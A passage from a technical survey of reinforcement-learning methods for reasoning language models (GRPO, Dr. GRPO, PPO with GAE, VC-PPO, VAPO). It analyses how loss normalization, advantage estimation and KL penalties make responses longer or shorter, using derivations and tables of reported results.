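The length controls also affected other parts of training. ALP, for example, penalizes length more on easy prompts than on hard ones, which may affect what the model learns. RLOO-LP, ALP and DRPO had similar peaks on the smallest model, so the peaks are less likely to come from one method's side effects. But the experiment can't isolate the effect of length alone, because it compares ways of training that lead to different lengths.

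### A gain that came with longer answers

In *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), accuracy and length rose together in an experiment that was not about length. The researchers wanted to concentrate GRPO's advantage, which is normally the same for every token, on the tokens where the model had been undecided. They therefore measured the margin between the two most probable next tokens:

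$$M = p_1 - p_2$$

The MCPO method treats a token as certain if its margin is 0.9 or more and as fully uncertain if its margin is 0.3 or less. In a response with a positive advantage, an uncertain token gets up to four times as much credit as a certain one. In a response with a negative advantage, it gets as little as a quarter of the penalty that a certain token gets. The mean advantage over the response stays the same. If a successful response had three tokens with margins of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.20, they would get 0.43, 0.86 and 1.71 times the usual advantage.

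The researchers compared MCPO with GRPO on two base models. They repeated the comparison on five random selections of training problems for MiniCPM5-2B-Base and three for Qwen3-4B-Base. The table gives mean accuracy over six sets of competition problems and mean answer length.

| Model | GRPO | MCPO |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-2B-Base | 29.4%, 1,208 tokens | 36.0%, 3,275 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 23.0%, 1,621 tokens | 27.8%, 3,697 tokens |

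MCPO was more accurate in all eight comparisons. For MiniCPM5, the gain was 6.55 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 9.0). Across all ten runs with that model, the correlation between accuracy and answer length was 0.87. The two GRPO runs with the shortest answers, averaging 652 and 831 tokens, had the lowest accuracy, and MCPO improved on them the most. Part of the gain may therefore come from avoiding very short answers.

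On MiniCPM5, MCPO added about 12 points on problems that GRPO solved sometimes but not usually, and only about one point on problems that GRPO solved more than three quarters of the time. Either longer reasoning or better credit for the decisive steps could explain this pattern, since both should help most on problems of medium difficulty.

The two effects may also be connected. The researchers suggest that uncertain tokens often begin a new step in the reasoning. When an answer is wrong, GRPO penalizes these tokens as much as any others, which could make the model less likely to start new steps. MCPO penalizes them less, so it might improve accuracy by keeping answers from getting too short. The researchers haven't tested this idea.

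These results don't conflict with the peak that Nohara and colleagues found. Both groups trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from the same collection and tested it on AIME 2024. GRPO scored 11.9% on that test with a mean of 2,704 tokens, and MCPO scored 16.6% with 5,887, while the best policy from Nohara and colleagues averaged about 6,600. The training set-ups differ too much to plot these figures on one curve, but MCPO's answers may have been short enough that further reasoning still helped.

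The MCPO paper says that a GRPO baseline with answers of the same length is needed to separate the two effects. It also proposes giving the extra credit to random tokens. If that improved accuracy as much as MCPO did, choosing the uncertain tokens would not explain the gain.

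## Dividing the loss by the length of each response

The loss function can make responses longer even when the reward depends only on correctness. The original GRPO loss divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. In March 2025, Liu and colleagues argued that this division causes part of the growth in length that many people had taken as a sign of reasoning.

### The GRPO loss

For each prompt $x$, GRPO samples $N$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_N$, computes an advantage $A_i$ for each one, and changes the parameters to increase

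$$\mathcal{J}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right]$$

The loss is this quantity with its sign reversed. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability at sampling. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. As in PPO, the clip and the minimum together remove a token's incentive to change further once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction. Some versions, including the one in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), also subtract a KL penalty.

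At the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1, and the gradient for one group is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

The factor $1/|y_i|$ is per-sequence normalization. Because of it, each token gets a push of $A_i/|y_i|$, where the policy gradient would give it $A_i$. For advantages of plus and minus one, the push per token is:

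| | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Wrong answer | −0.01 | −0.001 |

Dividing the loss by length gives each token in a short response a larger update than each token in a long one. Training therefore favours short answers among the correct ones and discourages long answers less among the wrong ones. Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, an early newsletter post about the paper, gives the example of the stop token, which a correct answer of 10 tokens pushes up a hundred times as hard as a correct answer of 1,000.

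A short program in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares two responses with the same advantage, one 4 tokens long and the other 7. Per-sequence normalization gives each token a gradient of 0.25 in the shorter response and 0.14 in the longer one. Dividing both losses by the same constant instead gives every token a gradient of 0.14.

The penalty on a long wrong answer is diluted only when each response's loss is divided by that response's own length, as in per-sequence normalization. This method is easy to mistake for the neutral choice because it gives every response the same total weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, even recommends it as a remedy for creeping length, and wrongly attributes the diluted penalty to token-level normalization. Token-level normalization gives all tokens in a group or batch the same weight,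 so a wrong answer that is ten times as long gets ten times the total penalty.

### Why the policy gradient has no such factor

The expected reward on a prompt is the sum, over all possible responses, of each response's probability times its reward:

$$J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$$

The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

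A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Every token in this sum has a weight of one, regardless of the response's length. Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the gradient on average, and multiplying the whole gradient by a constant changes only the size of the step. But $1/|y|$ differs between responses, so multiplying each response's term by it changes the gradient's direction.

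Running the derivation backwards shows what the divided gradient maximizes. If the baseline is a fixed number $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-b}{|y|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-b}{|y|}\right]$$

Dividing the loss by length has the same average effect as keeping the ordinary loss and replacing the reward with $(R-b)/|y|$, where $R$ is the original reward, $b$ is the baseline and $|y|$ is the response length in tokens. If a wrong answer has $R=0$ and the baseline is 0.5, the new reward is −0.005 for a wrong answer of 100 tokens and −0.0005 for one of 1,000 tokens. A policy that can't solve a problem can still raise this reward by writing more.

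The baseline is also no longer neutral, because it now subtracts $b/|y|$ from the value of every response, which is a smaller amount for longer responses. The equation is only approximate for GRPO, whose actual baseline varies from group to group.

### A policy that only decides when to stop

An artificial policy with a single parameter shows how the division can reverse the effect of an update. This is an illustration, and no real language model is this simple. The policy stops with the same probability $h$ at every position, so it writes a response of length $L$ with probability

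$$(1-h)^{L-1}\,h$$

Let $z=\log\frac{h}{1-h}$ be the logit of $h$. Raising $z$ makes the policy stop sooner. The derivative of $\log h$ with respect to $z$ is $1-h$, and that of $\log(1-h)$ is $-h$. Adding one stop and $L-1$ continuations gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\log\pi(L)=(1-h)-(L-1)h=1-hL$$

The mean length is $1/h$. Making a shorter response more likely raises the stop probability, and making a longer one more likely lowers it.

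Suppose the policy writes four responses, of 50, 200, 200 and 1,000 tokens, and only the two 200-token responses are correct. The table shows each response's contribution to the gradient when $h$ is 0.004. Positive contributions make future responses shorter.

| Length | Correct | Advantage | Plain gradient, $A(1-hL)$ | Divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | no | −1 | −0.8 | −0.016 |
| 200 | yes | +1 | +0.2 | +0.001 |
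| 200 | yes | +1 | +0.2 | +0.001 |
| 1,000 | no | −1 | +3.0 | +0.003 |
| Mean | | | +0.65 | −0.00275 |

The plain gradient pushes the policy to stop sooner, mostly because of the long failure. Dividing by length shrinks the long failure's contribution by a factor of 1,000 but the short failure's by a factor of only 50. The short failure then dominates, and the policy learns to write more.

The direction doesn't depend on the choice of $h$. Since the advantages sum to zero, the plain gradient is

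$$-\frac{h}{4}\,(-50+200+200-1000)=+162.5\,h$$

and the divided one is

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(-\frac{1}{50}+\frac{1}{200}+\frac{1}{200}-\frac{1}{1000}\right)=-0.00275$$

The two numbers are on different scales. Dividing the plain gradient at $h=0.004$ by the group's mean length of 362.5 tokens gives about +0.0018, so the two effects are similar in size and opposite in direction.

For right-or-wrong rewards, the plain gradient shortens responses whenever the right answers have the lower mean length. The divided gradient depends instead on how the mean of $1/L$ differs between right and wrong answers, and a single very short response can determine that mean. If the wrong answers had been 600 and 1,000 tokens long instead of 50 and 1,000, both gradients would have shortened responses. If the 50-token and 1,000-token responses had been right and the others wrong, both gradients in the table would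 have changed sign, and dividing by length would have shortened responses.

When correctness is independent of length, neither version has any expected effect on length, because right and wrong answers have the same expected $L$ and the same expected $1/L$, and the positive and negative advantages cancel. In this model, the division can distort the pressure that comes from a length difference between right and wrong answers, but it can't create pressure when there is no difference.

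A real policy can do something this one cannot, which is to behave differently once an attempt has gone wrong. Suppose it has a separate stop probability for failed attempts, also 0.004, and every failed attempt gets an advantage of −1. The plain gradient for that probability is zero on average, because $hL$ averages 1. With the division, it is

$$-\big(\mathbb{E}[1/L]-h\big)=-(0.022-0.004)=-0.018$$

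so failed attempts get longer. A separate stop probability for successful attempts would rise by the same reasoning, making them shorter. This is closer to what Liu and colleagues describe, and it doesn't require right and wrong answers to differ in length beforehand.

### GRPO without the two divisions

Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected version called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The first change takes one line of code. The program now divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens it allows, instead of by the number of tokens in the response.

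Both versions were used to train the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on problems from the MATH dataset, with prompts in DeepSeek-R1's template. Reward and response length rose together at first in both runs. Once the reward rose more slowly, responses kept getting longer only in the run with the original GRPO. The model from that run also gave much longer wrong answers than the other model on five maths benchmarks.

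Dividing the loss by response length cannot explain the early growth under Dr. GRPO, which gives every token the same weight. More useful reasoning may have caused it, since length and reward rose together. The division is a better explanation for the later growth, which brought little extra reward.

A second comparison used Llama-3.2-3B, an open model that was weak at maths. Ordinary GRPO raised both its accuracy and its response length, which could have been mistaken for long reasoning emerging in Llama too. Dr. GRPO limited the growth in length, and accuracy still improved. After extra pretraining on maths text, one version of Llama rose from 6.0% to 14.8% on average over the five benchmarks with Dr. GRPO, and another, pretrained on questions joined to their answers, rose from 0.1% to 20.7%.

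Interconnects objected that Liu and colleagues had not shown better final performance, which it considers the real goal. The objection is fair about accuracy, but they claimed only to reach similar accuracy with fewer tokens. Their strongest model, trained with Dr. GRPO from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (43.3%). The models they compared it with came from other projects with different training, so this result can't show whether the new loss helped.

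The comparisons also change two things at once. For right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation depends only on how many of the $N$ responses are right. If $k$ are right, it is

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(N-k)}}{N}$$

as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out. It is largest when half the responses are right, so dividing by it gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always or almost never solves. If one response in ten is right, its advantage is 3 with the division and 0.9 without it. In an evenly split group, a right answer's advantage is 1 with the division and 0.5 without it.

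Hard prompts can favour longer responses and easy prompts shorter ones. Removing the division reduces the influence of both, so the net effect on length depends on how many of each the training data contain. A run that removed only the division by length would show how much of the change in response length came from removing each division.

Interconnects also reports a colleague's concern that Dr. GRPO gives less weight to the one right answer in ten, which may be what the model most needs to learn from. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies noisier gradients as another drawback. One likely reason is that each response now contributes in proportion to its number of tokens, so a few long responses can dominate an update.

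### The same division in PPO code

Several projects had reproduced R1-Zero's growth in length with PPO, whose formula sums over tokens without dividing by response length. Liu and colleagues read the code of five open-source PPO implementations and found that all five divided by length anyway. Three were general training libraries (TRL, OpenRLHF and verl), and two were reproductions of R1-Zero (SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero). The growth in those two reproductions is therefore not evidence against a length bias in the loss.

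The mismatch between formula and code predates GRPO. Liu and colleagues suspect that it came from pretraining, where programs pack text into sequences of a fixed length and average the loss over each sequence. Dividing by this constant length makes the computation more numerically stable. In reinforcement learning, the same code divides by the length of each response, which varies.

Interconnects calls the criticism of these libraries too simple. Averaging within each response had long been standard practice, and before reasoning models, developers cared about the reward and paid little attention to how length changed. Averaging this way can also help, for example when the loss includes a KL penalty, because one token with a huge penalty then affects the scale of only its own response.

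Some of these libraries have since changed. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* states that the library's GRPO loss no longer includes the factor $1/|y_i|$, and cites Liu and colleagues' finding as the reason. The verl documentation describes a setting that divides by a global constant instead. Two papers that report training with GRPO may therefore have used different losses.

### Right and wrong answers in trained models

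If the division by length were the main cause of the growth in R1-Zero's responses, its wrong answers should have lengthened much more than its right ones. Liu and colleagues compared R1-Zero with its base model on 500 MATH questions. The table gives mean lengths in characters, excluding truncated responses.

| Response | Base model | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
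| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |
| Not in the required format | 881 | 7,870 | 8.9 times |

Right and wrong answers grew by almost the same factor. Wrong answers were about two thirds longer than right ones both before and after training, a gap that Liu and colleagues attribute to harder questions. Dividing the loss by response length would, on its own, favour shorter right answers, so it is a poor explanation for the eightfold growth of right answers.

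This comparison doesn't rule out a contribution from the loss. The same parameters produce both successful and failed attempts, so if the model learned to keep writing in failed attempts, it could have started doing so in successful ones too. The groups also contain different questions before and after training, because R1-Zero solved most of the problems that the base model had got wrong. Finally, the comparison leaves out truncated responses, which removes the longest failures.

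The added reasoning was not always useful, either. For each question on which R1-Zero had sometimes reconsidered its work, Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses from the model. On nearly half of these questions, the responses in which it reconsidered were no more accurate than the others. But a model may reconsider more often when its reasoning is already going wrong, which would make reconsidering look less useful than it is.

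Nohara and colleagues tracked the gap in length between right and wrong answers during training. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, wrong answers were much longer than right ones under per-sequence normalization, as the theory predicts. But DRPO, which gives more weight to short correct responses, also produced a large gap, so a large gap alone does not show that per-sequence normalization caused it.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* predicts that the bias depends on accuracy: the preference for short right answers should be stronger when most answers are right, and the preference for long wrong answers should be stronger when most are wrong. The paper describes the effect in GRPO as fairly small, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance. The way advantages are calculated supports this. If seven of eight answers are right, the wrong one gets seven times the advantage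 of each right one, with the opposite sign. The paper reports a stronger effect in GSPO, which clips far more tokens.

Training on only right or only wrong answers removes this balance, so it should make the bias easier to see. Mu and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to study what a model learns from each kind of answer. They computed the advantages from the whole group as usual, then discarded either all the right answers or all the wrong ones before the update. They repeated the runs with Liu and colleagues' loss to check that the length bias had not caused their results.

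Per-sequence normalization should make responses longer when training uses only wrong answers, so a lower token limit at evaluation should reduce accuracy more. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 with limits of 32,768 and 8,192 tokens.

| Training | Loss | 32,768 tokens | 8,192 tokens | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.8% | 19.2% | 9.6 |
| Wrong answers only | GRPO | 35.0% | 29.7% | 5.3 |
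| Wrong answers only | length bias removed | 33.2% | 28.3% | 4.9 |
| Right answers only | GRPO | 34.0% | 30.3% | 3.8 |
| Right answers only | length bias removed | 33.7% | 30.0% | 3.7 |

When training used only wrong answers, the drop was 5.3 points under ordinary GRPO and 4.9 without the bias. On AMC 2023, another maths competition, the drops were 4.8 and 4.2. Both differences are small but in the predicted direction. Even after training on only wrong answers with ordinary GRPO, the model depended less on long responses than it had before training. Responses that ran past the training limit of 8,192 tokens normally counted as wrong, and even a diluted penalty may have been enough to discourage them.

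These accuracy figures measure length only indirectly, since a wrong answer can grow longer without changing them. Fatemi and colleagues also attribute long wrong answers to the loss, but they dispute Liu and colleagues' explanation of how it causes them.

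## Advantage estimates, the stop token and failed answers

Fatemi and colleagues argue that failure makes responses longer, because a model that keeps receiving a negative reward can lower its training loss by writing more, even if the extra text doesn't help. In their account, the longer text occasionally reaches a right answer, which training reinforces. Accuracy and length then rise together, although responses first grew because the extra length lowered the loss. Most of the argument concerns PPO and depends on how PPO estimates advantages.

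### Generalized advantage estimation

PPO's value model predicts the final reward at every point in a response. The change in this prediction from one token to the next is an estimate of how much the token helped. For a response of $T$ tokens that earns a reward $r$ at the end, the changes are

$$\delta_t = V_{t+1}-V_t \ \text{ for } t<T, \qquad \delta_T = r-V_T$$

where $V_t$ is the prediction just before token $t$. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the changes from token $t$ onwards and gives later ones less weight:

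$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

Suppose the predictions before three tokens are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, and the response then earns a reward of 1. The changes are 0, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\lambda=0$, the advantages equal these changes. With $\lambda=1$, each advantage is the reward minus the prediction before that token, which gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, used the method to train simulated robots to run and stand up. They showed that $\lambda=1$ gives a very noisy gradient that is correct on average, no matter how inaccurate the value model is. Lower $\lambda$ reduces the noise and adds a systematic error only when the value model is inaccurate.

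PPO implementations for language models commonly use $\lambda=0.95$. The final reward then has a weight of 0.36 twenty tokens before the end and about 0.006 a hundred tokens before it. In a response of several thousand tokens, the advantage estimates for nearly all tokens therefore depend on the value model's predictions and hardly at all on the final reward.

### A loss that shrinks with length

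Fatemi and colleagues calculate PPO's average loss over a response, which is proportional to the mean advantage with its sign reversed. Let $R=r-V_T$ be the gap between the reward and the last prediction. This gap enters the last token's advantage with weight 1, the one before with weight $\lambda$, and so on back to the start. In a long response the weights add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, so dividing by the length gives

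$$L_{\text{avg}}\propto-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

plus an error from the other prediction changes. With $\lambda=0.95$ and $R=-0.5$, the loss is 0.5/(1,000 × 0.05) = 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. The long failure has the smaller loss. With $R=+0.5$ the signs flip, to −0.01 and −0.001, and the short success has the smaller loss. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours long wrong answers and short right ones.

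The conclusion does not follow from these numbers. PPO computes the loss on responses the model has already written, so the update can only change token probabilities and can't reduce the loss by changing $T$. A loss close to zero may just mean that the response has little influence on the update.

The gradient pushes failed answers to grow longer because of $\lambda$, which Schulman and colleagues show works like an extra discount on later changes. If the value model makes the same wrong prediction everywhere, only the final gap is left, and a token's advantage is $R$ times $\lambda$ to the power of its distance from the end. When $R$ is negative, the stop token and the tokens that lead into the final answer get the heaviest penalties, so training postpones the ending, whereas a positive $R$ brings it forward.

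For a policy that stops with the same probability $h$ at every token, the average push on the logit of $h$ is

$$R\,\frac{(1-h)(1-\lambda)}{1-\lambda(1-h)}$$

even if the loss isn't divided by length. With $h=0.004$, $\lambda=0.95$ and $R=-0.5$, this is −0.46, so responses get longer. With $\lambda=1$ it is zero.

An accurate value model would also remove the effect. If the reward is always −0.5 and the model predicts −0.5, then $R$ is zero and postponing it has no benefit. Fatemi and colleagues expect the predictions to stay between zero and the true reward, because a penalty discourages the value model from moving away from its previous version. But the previous version is also updated during training, so the penalty should only slow the predictions' approach to the true reward.

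The error term can also be as large as the main one. It is at most $\epsilon/(1-\lambda)$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest change in the prediction from one token to the next. If the prediction drifts evenly by 0.5 over 1,000 tokens, $\epsilon$ is 0.0005 and the error can reach 0.01, the size of the loss in the example. Errors in the value model can therefore cancel or reverse the predicted effect of failure.

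### Training on problems the model cannot solve

Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four OlympiadBench problems that the model had failed in every one of many attempts. The reward stayed at −0.5, the value for a boxed wrong answer, throughout training. Responses still grew longer, and the policy loss fell as they did.

The fall in the loss is weak evidence, because the formula reduces a failed response's loss whenever the response gets longer, whatever the cause. The reward never changed, so neither a reward that favors length nor success through longer reasoning can explain the growth in length. The discounting effect of $\lambda$ can explain it if the value model had not yet learned to expect −0.5.

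Repeating the run with $\lambda=1$ would be a good test. Fatemi and colleagues trained on four OlympiadBench problems with that setting, but the training targets for the value model grew exponentially from about step 100. They attribute the growth to $\lambda=1$. This explanation is puzzling because the target is the advantage plus the current prediction, and with $\lambda=1$ that sum should equal the reward of −0.5. Some other part of the program, such as a KL penalty added to the rewards, may have caused the growth.

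### A second phase on solvable problems

If failure lengthens responses, training on problems the model sometimes solves should shorten them. Fatemi and colleagues tested this with three sets of four AIME 2024 problems, which the model solved in 37.5%, 25% and 16% of attempts on average. On all three sets, responses got shorter as accuracy rose, under both PPO and GRPO. GRPO doesn't use $\lambda$, so discounting by $\lambda$ can't be the only reason responses got shorter.

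They propose adding a short second phase of training to models that already reason at length. In their main experiment, they used PPO to train two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on eight difficult problems from MATH for fewer than 60 steps. The table gives accuracy and mean response length before and after this phase.

| Test | 1.5B model, accuracy | 1.5B model, tokens | 7B model, accuracy | 7B model, tokens |
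|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9% → 90.3% | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3% → 51.7% | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4% → 88.1% | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% → 53.1% | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7% → 58.1% | 1,093 → 701 |

Averaged over the four tests, response length fell by 54% for the smaller model and 40% for the larger one. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 57.0% to 58.4% for the smaller model and from 71.6% to 72.1% for the larger one, but only because of a large gain on MMLU-STEM. Accuracy fell on every maths test, by 1.2 to 3.2 points. Training also penalized responses without a boxed answer, so part of the MMLU-STEM gain may come from giving answers in the expected form. The researchers picked saved versions of the models that gave short and still reasonably accurate responses,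 and they note that other versions were more accurate or gave shorter responses.

These are still large savings for a small loss in accuracy. But they don't show that failure made the responses long in the first place, because training that rewards correct answers will shorten responses whenever the successful attempts at a problem are shorter.

### What a failed answer does in a GRPO group

Fatemi and colleagues also dispute Liu and colleagues' explanation of length growth under GRPO, which is that dividing by response length weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. They object that a longer response adds more terms to the sum being divided, so the numerator grows along with the denominator.

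This is true of the loss's value but not of its gradient. Just after sampling, every probability ratio is 1, so a response with advantage $A$ contributes $-A$ to the loss whether it has 100 tokens or 10,000. But in a response of $T$ tokens, each token's gradient is weighted by $A/T$. A longer response therefore puts less weight on the stop token and on the token where the reasoning went wrong, and the added tokens elsewhere don't make up for this. Liu and colleagues' argument was about these per-token weights, so the objection doesn't refute it.

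Fatemi and colleagues use the same division by length to explain why GRPO favours short correct answers. They compare the first tokens of two correct responses with the same advantage. Other things being equal, the first token of the shorter response gets the larger update, because the update is proportional to $1/T$. Without the division, the two updates would be equal.

In their theorem about failed answers, they hold the rest of the group fixed and let the policy change only at the last token of one response, the stop token. Lowering that token's probability reduces the loss if the advantage is negative, and raising it reduces the loss if the advantage is positive. They conclude that a negative advantage is sufficient to encourage longer responses.

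The calculation is correct but leaves out most of the update. A failed response of 1,000 tokens has 999 tokens besides the stop token, and the negative advantage makes those less likely too. At many of them, the model could have stopped but continued. When the loss weights every token equally, the combined updates from a group favor longer responses only if the group's right answers are longer than its wrong ones.

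The theorem also leaves out the right answers in the group, whose positive advantages raise the probability of stopping. In a group of four with one right answer, the right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. With equal token weights, the four answers' contributions to the stop token's update add up to zero. Dividing by length can make the total positive. If the right answer has 500 tokens and the wrong ones have 1,500 each, the contributions are +0.0035 from the right answer and −0.0004 from each wrong one, so on balance the group makes stopping more likely.

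A real policy could still learn to stop less often in failed attempts alone. Some of the extra length would be useful, because a model that has reached a wrong answer can only correct it by continuing.

If every answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the wrong answers contribute no training signal. *NGRPO* (2025) describes a method that adds an imaginary response with the highest possible reward to the group. With four wrong answers, the mean reward becomes 0.2 instead of 0, so each wrong answer gets a negative advantage. On test problems, responses first became shorter under this method and then held steady, while under PPO, GRPO and a GRPO variant called DAPO they kept getting shorter. The stronger penalty on failure may have limited the shortening, but it did not make responses longer.

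Other evidence suggests that wrong answers do contribute to length. *RL in Name Only?* compares two versions of a fine-tuning method and finds that the model writes longer responses when it learns from both correct and incorrect responses than when it learns from correct ones alone. The paper attributes this to spreading each penalty over more tokens, which is closer to Liu and colleagues' explanation than to the stop-token theorem.

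### When the value model is wrong

Failure under PPO with $\lambda=0.95$ is not enough to lengthen responses. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on difficult competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Response length and accuracy both dropped sharply as soon as training began.

They traced the collapse to the value model, which had started as a copy of a reward model, a common practice. A reward model learns to score complete responses and tends to give an unfinished one a lower score the earlier it breaks off. Used as a value model, it therefore predicts a higher reward as the response gets longer, even if the added text contributes nothing. GAE counts each rise towards the advantages of the tokens before it. Early tokens have more rises after them, so their advantages were too high,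 and the language model came to favour early tokens over later ones.

To correct this, Yuan and colleagues trained the value model on the frozen policy's responses before starting reinforcement learning, and the collapse disappeared. Their method, VC-PPO, also lets the value model and the policy use different $\lambda$. The value model learns from targets computed with $\lambda=1$, so the final reward reaches every token undiminished, while the policy can use a lower $\lambda$ to reduce noise. The table shows accuracy on AIME with a context of 8,000 tokens.

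| Training | $\lambda$ for the policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 29.4% |
| GRPO | – | 35.8% |

Ordinary PPO, where responses collapsed, and the main VC-PPO setting both used $\lambda=0.95$ for the policy. The value model therefore mattered more than the policy's $\lambda$, which is consistent with a low $\lambda$ doing harm only when the value model's predictions are wrong.

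ByteDance researchers developed the approach further in *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). They set the policy's $\lambda$ according to the length $T$ of each response:

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha T}, \qquad \alpha=0.05$$

This gives a $\lambda$ of 0.98 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. It also happens to remove length from Fatemi and colleagues' formula, because $T(1-\lambda)$ is always 20. A failure with $R=-0.5$ therefore has an average loss of about 0.025 at any length. VAPO's loss also weights every token equally, instead of averaging within each response first.

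Responses still grew during VAPO's training and became longer than under DAPO. A smaller average loss for long failures can't explain this growth. More useful reasoning is a more plausible explanation, because accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 60%, compared with 50% for DAPO. Without value-model pretraining, VAPO reached only 11%, and with a fixed $\lambda$ it reached 45%. Ordinary PPO ended at 5%, and its model had stopped reasoning and answered directly.

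Later results make the choice of $\lambda$ look less important. In *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths and averaged its accuracy over four sets of competition problems. PPO scored 38.8% with $\lambda=1$ and 38.9% with a length-dependent $\lambda$, and GRPO scored 38.1%. Their own method, which applies $\lambda$ only at improbable tokens, where a new step of reasoning often begins, scored 41.0%. Contrary to what Fatemi and colleagues would predict, PPO with $\lambda=1$ was neither unstable nor clearly worse than PPO with a length-dependent $\lambda$ in this experiment.

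Gong and colleagues also point out that Open-Reasoner-Zero, which used PPO with $\lambda=1$ and no KL penalty, produced steadily longer responses. Discounting can't have caused that growth, but dividing by length might have, since Liu and colleagues found that division in the project's code.

### A KL penalty that adds up over tokens

Many PPO programs subtract the KL penalty from the reward at every token. In *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (Ye, Pham and colleagues, 2025), the expected total reward is

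$$\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_t$$

where $R$ is now the reward for the whole response and $D_t$ is the divergence between the policy and the reference model at token $t$. No $D_t$ is negative, so each further token can only add to the cost. If $\beta$ is 0.01 and the average divergence is 0.01 per token, a response of 1,000 tokens loses 0.1 and one of 10,000 tokens loses 1, as much as a right answer typically earns. The penalty is zero at the start of training, when the two models are identical, and begins to discourage length as they drift apart.

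To offset this cost, Ye and colleagues added what they call an exploration reward, which in its simplest form depends only on length:

$$0.8\times\text{correct}+0.2\times\left(-\frac{C}{|y|}\right)$$

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and $C$ is a positive constant. If $C$ were 500, lengthening a response from 500 to 1,000 tokens would add 0.1 to the reward, and lengthening it from 1,000 to 2,000 would add only 0.05. With the KL penalty from the example above, the best length for a response whose correctness doesn't change would be 1,000 tokens.

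Responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not get longer during training on MATH when the reward was for correctness alone. They did get longer when the exploration reward was added, and the model began to backtrack and check its work. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's maths responses got longer even without the exploration reward, but its coding responses got longer only when that reward was added. All these runs used PPO with $\lambda=0.95$ and a KL penalty, so whether responses grew under a reward for correctness alone depended on the model and the task.

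Models often earned the exploration reward by repeating text, so Ye and colleagues tried a second version in which GPT-4o scored the effort and creativity of the reasoning. Training with an exploration reward raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 13.3% to 23.3% on AIME 2024, a gain of three problems out of 30. The comparison did not include a run that rewarded only correctness, so the gain may have little to do with length. None of the experiments removed the KL penalty, which would have been the most direct way to measure the penalty's effect.

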